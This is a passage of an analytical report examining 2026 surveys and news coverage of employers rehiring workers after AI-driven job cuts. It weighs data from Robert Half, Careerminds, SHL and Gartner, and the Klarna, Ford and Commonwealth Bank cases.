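The surveys count different things. For example, a company might cut 100 jobs because of AI and later restore 30 of them. It invites 12 former employees back, eight accept, and it fills the other 22 posts with new people. SHL's question would pick up the 12 invitations, although only eight people were rehired. Robert Half would count the company as one organisation that had restored jobs, even if it had restored only one. Careerminds would put it among the companies that had refilled between 25% and 50% of the roles they cut.

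In Robert Half's survey, 32% of American hiring managers whose organisations had eliminated positions because of AI said they later had to restore the same or similar roles, according to Hong, who dated the survey to July 2026. Asked why, 40% of that group said the work required knowledge of the organisation that AI could not replace, 39% mentioned managing relationships, 38% said the work needed more human oversight and quality control than expected, and 39% cited an increase in business. Managers could give several reasons. A company that restores roles because its business has grown has not necessarily found that its AI doesn't work.

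Robert Half has described this result in two incompatible ways on its website. *Navigating the AI era* gives it as three in ten of those who had eliminated positions, which matches the 32%. *The AI hiring paradox* describes three in ten employers as having cut positions and later restored them, which would mean three in ten of all employers. The second version applies a share of the companies that had cut jobs to every company. Fortune made the reverse mistake when it applied a share of all workers to the replaced ones.

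Robert Half surveyed more than 2,000 hiring managers for the figures in *The AI hiring paradox*, but neither page gives the number who worked at organisations that had cut jobs because of AI. If one in ten did, the 32% would be based on only about 200 people's answers.

A separate Robert Half survey of 1,365 hiring managers in Canada produced a similar figure. Of employers that had cut jobs in the early stages of adopting AI, 34% had restored them or created very similar ones, according to Human Resources Director's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* Robert Half calls these "AI correction hires". The similar results make it less likely that the American figure was a fluke, but Robert Half carried out both surveys, so any bias in how it chose managers or worded questions could affect both.

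Robert Half earns money when companies hire, and it uses its research to sell its services. Its July announcement, Robert Half (2026), recommended working with a staffing firm, and *Navigating the AI era* says 89% of hiring managers find such firms effective at solving AI-related hiring problems.

Careerminds found far more rehiring. It surveyed 600 human resources leaders from 12 to 14 February 2026, all of whom had made layoffs in the previous 12 months, according to Innovative Human Capital. Tilo reported that 32.7% of the organisations that had made layoffs because of AI had already refilled between a quarter and half of the roles, and 35.6% had refilled more than half. If the companies were of similar size, they had refilled at least 26% of the roles they cut and at most 60%. The lower figure is for the case where every company was at the bottom of its range and the remaining 31.7% had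 refilled nothing.

Human Resources Director's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reports that just over a fifth of respondents said AI had fully replaced the eliminated roles without operational problems, and 66.1% said it had successfully replaced some of them. More than half said AI needed more human insight than they had expected, while a little over 20% said their AI tools had performed poorly. Most of these companies seem to have cut more jobs than AI could take over, and then restored some of them.

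About 2% of respondents, only about a dozen people, said they had waited more than a year before rehiring. That is impossible if their layoffs took place within the previous 12 months, as Careerminds required for its sample. They may have been thinking of earlier layoffs, and other respondents may have done the same without giving an answer that shows it.

The two surveys' results are also hard to reconcile. About a third of the managers in Robert Half's survey reported restoring any roles, while more than two thirds of the organisations in Careerminds' survey had refilled at least a quarter of the roles they had cut. Careerminds surveyed human resources leaders, who see hiring across a whole company, whereas a manager in one department may not know what another has restored. Careerminds also questioned only people who had recently made layoffs. A company that lays people off every year probably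 hires every year too, and it may count ordinary recruitment as a reversal.

Careerminds, like SHL, offers a remedy for the problem it describes. Its announcement recommended its own Workforce Intelligence software, which maps employees' skills before a company decides whom to lay off.

Some summaries also count rehiring and regret together. TechSpot wrote that, in some studies, about a third of the companies that tried to replace workers with AI had either rehired some of them or regretted the decision. An executive may regret a layoff but leave the job empty because the company lacks the money or the former employee has found better work. Another may refill a job because sales have gone up, without regretting the layoff.

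### Forecasts by Gartner and Forrester

The research company Gartner forecast in October 2026 that 30% of employees replaced by AI will be rehired by 2029. The title of its press release includes a condition, "if organizations don't overhaul workforce planning", which Tilo left out when reporting the figure. According to SmarterArticles, Gartner analyst Tori Paulman told Computerworld that 30% was an average and that the figure for large companies was closer to 40%.

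Gartner's 30% is a forecast, so it cannot confirm that SHL has measured something that has already happened. The two figures are also hard to reconcile. If the 19.1% of American workers in SHL's survey were 30% of those AI had replaced, AI would already have replaced 64% of the workforce. At Gartner's rate, employers would rehire about 53,000 people after the AI-attributed job cuts that Challenger has counted since the start of 2025.

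Careerminds' figures suggest that employers may already have passed the 30% in Gartner's forecast, since respondents had refilled between 26% and 60% of the roles they cut. But Gartner's forecast is about rehiring the people who were laid off, while Careerminds counted refilled roles, which may have gone to new employees.

Gartner sells advice to companies on this kind of decision. It announced the forecast with a five-step planning method, which starts with the skills a company's strategy depends on, then estimates how much work there will be and how much of it AI can do. The condition also makes the forecast difficult to disprove, because if companies rehire far fewer than 30%, Gartner can say they improved their planning.

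Forrester, another research company, warned that companies may hire other people instead of the workers they laid off, according to Gadget Review's *The AI Boomerang*, which also reported that many of the jobs come back in other countries or at lower pay. SHL and Gartner, by contrast, both expect rehiring to cost employers more.

Reports of higher and lower pay for rehired workers may describe different companies. An engineer who knows why a particular part keeps failing can ask for more money than before, because nobody else knows. A company that needs someone to check routine documents can choose among many applicants and may look for the cheapest. Even when wages fall, rehiring can be expensive because the company has to recruit and train people after paying for the layoffs. Gadget Review reported that a third of employers in Careerminds' survey said they had spent more on restaffing than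 they had saved.

### Labour-market research from 2026

Research by organisations that don't sell staffing or assessment services gives little support to the idea that AI is replacing workers on a mass scale, though much of it also comes from surveys of employers. In the consulting firm McKinsey's 2026 survey, 14% of respondents said AI had reduced employment at their organisation, and two thirds reported little or no change. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that a year earlier, 32% had expected a reduction within twelve months.

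Rehiring might explain part of the difference between 32% and 14%, because a company that cuts 100 jobs and refills all of them would report no change. But it is just as possible that many planned cuts never took place, or that companies adopted AI more slowly than they had expected. McKinsey's figures describe total employment, so they don't distinguish between these possibilities.

Employers do not expect large job losses in the near future either. S&P Global asked companies around the world how AI investment would affect their staff numbers over the next year. The share expecting a decrease was only two percentage points higher than the share expecting an increase, and among small companies the share expecting an increase was three points higher.

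SHRM surveyed 14,245 American workers to estimate how many jobs automation could displace. It found that tasks had become more automated over the past year, but the share of jobs at high risk had fallen from 6% to 5.1%. SHL's result would mean that AI had already displaced almost four times as many workers as SHRM considers at high risk, and that employers had then asked all of them to return.

SHL's British figure has the same problem. CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, surveyed 2,019 employers in autumn 2025 and found that about one in six expected AI to reduce their headcount. If those employers had a sixth of the country's workers, they would have had to replace 78% of their staff with AI and invite all of them back to produce SHL's 13%. The comparison is rough, since SHL's respondents may have lost their jobs earlier and large employers may have been more likely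 to expect cuts. But even if those employers had half of all British workers, they would have had to replace and invite back about a quarter of their staff.

None of this research measures rehiring directly. Payroll records could show how many people leave an employer and later return, which would put an upper limit on AI rebounding. To find out how many of them had lost their jobs to AI, researchers would also need to know whether, while they were gone, a program took over their work, colleagues absorbed it or nobody did it.

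## Why the reports named Klarna and how well it fits

In the autumn of 2026, reporters often used Klarna to illustrate SHL's figures. Most of what they wrote about the company came from a single interview that Siemiatkowski gave Bloomberg in May 2025.

### The coverage of October and November 2026

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose articles many other outlets carry, published Bussewitz's article on 29 October, the day SHL introduced its term. The article advised workers whose former employers want them back, and only two of its sentences were about Klarna. Bussewitz wrote that the company had begun recruiting human customer service representatives again "last year", and that Siemiatkowski had acknowledged to Bloomberg that Klarna's reliance on a chatbot to cut costs had gone too far. Ford was the only other company she named as having changed course. A Ford spokesperson gave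 AP a statement, but the article contains none from Klarna.

AP softened the article the same day. In the early version, AP wrote that reversals were frequent enough "to acquire trend status and a nickname", the "AI boomerang". AP kept the nickname but dropped "trend status" in the revised version by Bussewitz, which the Utah news site KSL.com posted that afternoon. The Klarna passage stayed the same.

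The story was still spreading on 1 November, when the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti ran a short summary, *AP* (2026), and reported in the headline that businesses had begun to bring back employees dismissed because of AI. Bussewitz had written that this happens "occasionally" and at "some companies", but the headline omitted both qualifications.

International Business Times UK published *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) the same day. According to its summary, Klarna and Ford "are rehiring workers" because AI systems had failed to deliver the expected results. It named the same two companies as AP, in the same order and under the same nickname, so AP was probably its source. But Bussewitz had written that Klarna was recruiting, not that it had rehired anyone. This came a few paragraphs after she explained that some companies rehire people they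 had laid off, and a hurried reader could easily conclude that Klarna was doing the same.

Fortune followed on 9 November. Hong wrote that Klarna had begun recruiting human representatives "after relying heavily on AI chatbots" and that Siemiatkowski had acknowledged going too far. The article cites Bloomberg for this admission but links to AP's article. Hong also obtained a new statement from Klarna that it had begun directly hiring a "small number" of skilled people.

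Apart from Klarna's new statement, AP and Fortune both relied on the same interview, which was almost eighteen months old, so the several reports in twelve days don't amount to several confirmations.

### What Siemiatkowski admitted

The admission also changed as reporters passed it on. The table shows what had "gone too far" in each version.

| Date | Version | What had gone too far |
|---|---|---|
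| 8 May 2025 | Bloomberg, as reprinted in The Star | his "pursuit of cost-cutting", which advances in AI had fuelled |
| 8 May 2025 | Bloomberg, on its own site | cost-cutting "in customer service" |
| 29 October 2026 | Bussewitz | the company's "reliance on an AI chatbot to cut costs" |
| 9 November 2026 | Hong | the company's "reliance on automation" |

"Gone too far" was Bloomberg's summary, not a quotation. Siemiatkowski said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor". AP paraphrased Bloomberg's summary, and Fortune seems to have paraphrased AP. By Fortune's version, the sentence was about automation instead of cost.

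A reader would expect Klarna to automate less if it had automated too much, but if it had only spent too little on support, it could spend more and keep all its AI. Klarna recruited a few people and kept giving its AI assistant more work.

AP's wording is still defensible because Bloomberg connected the cost-cutting with AI, and Siemiatkowski's remarks in September 2025, as Reuters understood them, were closer to AP's version. But Bussewitz attributed the admission to the Bloomberg interview, where Siemiatkowski's quoted remarks were about cost. Hong's version is harder to defend because it leaves out cost.

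### Why reporters chose Klarna

Many companies say that AI makes them more efficient, but few say how many people's work it does. Klarna gave a number early, after one month, and meant it to start a discussion about jobs. Its communications lead, Filippa Bolz, told Gizmodo in 2024 that the company "chose to share the figure of 700" to indicate the long-term consequences of AI. When Klarna began recruiting agents the following year, reporters could compare the hiring with its earlier claim.

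Reporters could also quote a named chief executive, Klarna's Siemiatkowski, who admitted a mistake. He is a well-known founder who gives many interviews. Robert Half's hiring managers and SHL's workers are anonymous, so a reporter cannot ask them what happened.

Few other employers have said anything similar in public. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told Bussewitz that companies don't always publicize their reversals, and that some have to admit "quietly, with their tail between their legs" that they weren't ready. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research company Forrester expects employers to quietly reverse half of their AI layoffs by hiring abroad or at lower wages. Companies that refill jobs this way have little reason to announce it.

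Klarna was already a standard example and easy to find, though it was not the only candidate. In August 2025 the Australian technology magazine Information Age ended an article about another bank by mentioning Klarna and IBM as companies that had rehired staff. In September 2026 the Turkish newspaper article *Şirketlerin "insansız çalışma" hayali duvara çarptı* (Karaca, 2026) paired Klarna with Meta, which had backed away from a layoff plan after AI failed to bring the expected efficiency.

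These are good reasons for a reporter short of time to use Klarna as the example, but they don't make it typical. Reporters chose it because it had talked so much about its AI, and companies that say less may have had quite different experiences.

### Klarna against SHL's definition

In a clear case of AI rebounding, a company cuts its own employees' jobs because of AI, the AI falls short, and the company asks the same people to return. SHL's definition doesn't require the AI to fall short, but Beaumont gives this as the reason employers change their minds, and the news reports assume it.

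Klarna does not meet the employment criterion, because the people whose work the AI assistant took over worked for contractors. This matters because SHL asked workers whether the same employer had invited them back. If Klarna had recruited one of its former outsourced agents, that person would have been joining a new employer, not returning to the contractor.

AI reduced the amount of outsourced work Klarna bought. But Siemiatkowski told CBS News that there were "no layoffs or implications for employees" in the short term, and it is not known whether any outsourced agents lost their jobs. Klarna therefore meets this condition only in that AI replaced work.

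Whether the AI fell short is also uncertain, since Siemiatkowski was at least as critical of the outsourced agents. Later in May 2025, when someone asked him online where Klarna was hiring more people because of AI, he answered "Sales and 'always human', everything customer facing", PYMNTS reported. He evidently saw the new human support partly as something AI had made possible, which is different from repairing an AI failure.

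There is no evidence that Klarna asked anyone to return, and it advertised the new role publicly.

### Ford's 350 engineers

Ford's case concerns the quality of its cars. By mid-2024 recalls were costing the company $4.8 billion a year, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*. In June 2026 Ford's managers told reporters that the company had brought in 350 veteran engineers to train younger colleagues and reprogram AI tools that were not working well enough. Before designs reach a factory, the veterans also run mandatory weekly reviews to look for parts that might fail.

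Ford hired or promoted 350 experienced engineers over three years. Hong wrote that it "hired and promoted" them "in June", although the article links to Rogelberg's report, which gives the longer period. Bussewitz had correctly written that Ford said in June that it had hired or promoted them. Hong probably mistook the date of Ford's statement for the date of the hiring, and InternetUA repeated the mistake the next day.

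Ford did not rehire all 350 engineers either. Many were former employees and others came from suppliers, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, a reprint of Bloomberg's report. In The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026), the headline counts all of them as rehired, but the text describes them as "rehired, newly hired, or promoted". CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short* also counts all 350 as rehired. None of these reports gives the number who had worked for Ford before.

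It is also unclear why the former employees had left. Charles Poon, the vice president of hardware engineering, said Ford had "mistakenly" thought that introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements would produce a high-quality product, but The Next Web found him vague about the departures. The engineers may have retired, taken buyouts or lost their jobs in ordinary cost-cutting. Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried positions since 2020, and the 350 veterans equal about 7% of that total. Those who returned at the start of the three years must have left by mid-2023, when few companies had used generative AI for long. Automated inspection is older, so AI could still have played a part.

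The evidence that AI fell short is much stronger at Ford than at Klarna. Kumar Galhotra, Ford's chief operating officer, said the company had relied "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. But Ford responded by improving these systems. It now uses more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants to check details such as hose connections, and it has added over 100,000 automated tests that use AI.

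In June 2026 Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new cars, up from tenth the year before. Ford credits the veterans, but it also improved its AI in the same period, so we can't tell from the ranking how much each contributed. The survey also covers only the first 90 days of ownership. By late June, Ford had issued 51 recalls that year, affecting more than 11 million vehicles. Galhotra called recalls a lagging indicator, which is fair, since many of the recalled vehicles were built before the changes.

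### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, 45 of them because a new AI "voice bot" was answering customers' calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank reversed its decision within weeks. The union said no employer had told it of AI-related job cuts before, ITPro reported.

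The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union, the Finance Sector Union, disputed this in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, saying that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank eventually conceded that calls had risen, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, which cited the Australian Financial Review.

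Both claims about the calls could be true. If customers would have made 5,000 more calls a week without the bot, and the bot took 2,000 of them, staff would still have had 3,000 more than before. But even the bank's figure was a weak reason to cut 45 jobs. Forty-five full-time staff on Australia's standard 38-hour week would work 1,710 hours, or 51 minutes for each of the 2,000 calls. Agents also need time for notes and breaks, and some may have worked part-time, but few routine calls take nearly that long. The bank may have expected the bot to take more calls later.

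On 21 August the bank said that its assessment had not considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised and let the workers keep their jobs, move to another role in the bank or leave, the Cootamundra Herald reported.

The bank had decided to cut its own employees' jobs and had given AI as the reason. The union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, accused it of trying to "dress up job cuts as innovation", which would make AI more of an excuse than a cause, but the bank had still attributed the cuts to AI. The AI fell short because it did not reduce the work enough, though the bank did not say that the bot had answered customers badly. The bank made the offer to those same employees. But they could "continue" in their roles, so most had probably not left yet, and the bank cancelled their dismissal rather than rehiring anyone.

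### How the three cases compare

| | Klarna | Ford | Commonwealth Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own employees | No, contractors' agents | Many of the 350 | Yes |
| Jobs cut because of AI | AI replaced work, no confirmed dismissals | Unclear | Yes, according to the bank |
| AI fell short | Partly | Yes | Yes, calls still rose |
| Same people asked back | No evidence | Some | Yes, probably before they left |

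Commonwealth Bank fits best, but Bussewitz did not mention it, perhaps because the case involved only 45 of the bank's roughly 2,400 contact centre jobs and the decision was more than a year old. Klarna's decision was older still, though many more American readers know the company. Of the two companies AP and Fortune named, Ford is the better example because some of its engineers actually came back and it admitted that its AI had disappointed.

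### Errors that keep returning

Many articles state that Klarna dismissed 700 agents. In August 2026, a Polish telecoms site used the phrase *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna dismissed 700 employees") in the headline of Chum (2026). The article describes a fall in external operators from about 3,000 to 2,300 and work equal to 700 full-time posts, but neither is a count of dismissals.

Other writers wrongly connect the AI assistant with Klarna's layoffs of 2022. Klarna made those cuts half a year before ChatGPT existed, and none of the people laid off were customer service agents. Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* says Klarna laid off around 700 people that year "to make way for the new technology". Mora, in *Klarna Claimed Its AI Was Doing the Work of 700 Employees*, wrote that Klarna had used AI to take over the functions of those 700. The mistake is easy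 to make because the number of people laid off matches the number of employees whose work Klarna claimed its AI was doing. The layoff figure was also public from the first day, as TechCrunch reported it during the video call announcing the cuts, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside the Layoffs at Klarna*.

The claim that Klarna rehired the people it had replaced is just as common. Information Age wrote that Klarna had "rehired some of its human customer service staff". The website SightsIn Plus reported in a headline that Klarna was bringing back 700 human workers, but the pilot had two agents at the time of the interview behind that story.

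Some of the 2026 coverage also makes the decision look new. In September, Karaca presented Klarna's turn to human workers and Meta's retreat as the technology industry's first big tests, and in November IBTimes UK described Klarna's decision in the present tense. Klarna announced the change in May 2025, when models were much weaker, so its decision is poor evidence about what AI can do in late 2026.

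Some reports suggest that Klarna gave up on AI. IBTimes UK's *Klarna Slashed 40% of its Staff for AI* called the change a "dramatic reversal from AI back to human employees". The headline of Fortune's first report, by Ivanova, described Klarna as flipping "from AI-first to hiring people again". Fortune added the company's denial about six hours later but kept the headline. Tech.co began by saying that Klarna had gone back on its decision to replace workers with AI, and near the end quoted the company as saying that the pilot was "not a step back from automation".

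Klarna's later actions support the company on this point. It kept expanding its use of AI, and eight days after Fortune's November 2026 article, it released its new shopping assistant to a small group of users, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*.

### The case for using Klarna anyway

A reporter could reasonably answer that the agents' employment contracts matter little to the main point. Klarna had promoted the replacement of human work by AI more loudly than almost any other company. In December 2024 its chief executive said that AI could already do every job people do. Five months later he said that investing in human support was "the way of the future for us". The admission is more believable because he was preparing to sell shares partly by pointing to savings from AI, and so had good reason not to make it. Knowing about this later statement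 is useful to a manager who is thinking of copying Klarna's 2024 announcement.

This argument is sound, but it supports using Klarna only as an example of a company that cut support costs too far and then found that it needed better people for part of the work. Klarna had used more than 2,000 outsourced agents throughout and had always let customers ask for one, so it was not discovering for the first time that it needed people.

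The argument also suits AP's article better than Fortune's. AP wrote about the "AI boomerang", which in its loose sense covers companies that fill jobs with new people. Fortune used Klarna to illustrate AI rebounding, which requires a company to ask the same worker back. Klarna is a stretch even for the loose sense of "AI boomerang", because it wanted its new agents to replace outsourced ones and did not plan to give people back the work that AI had taken over.
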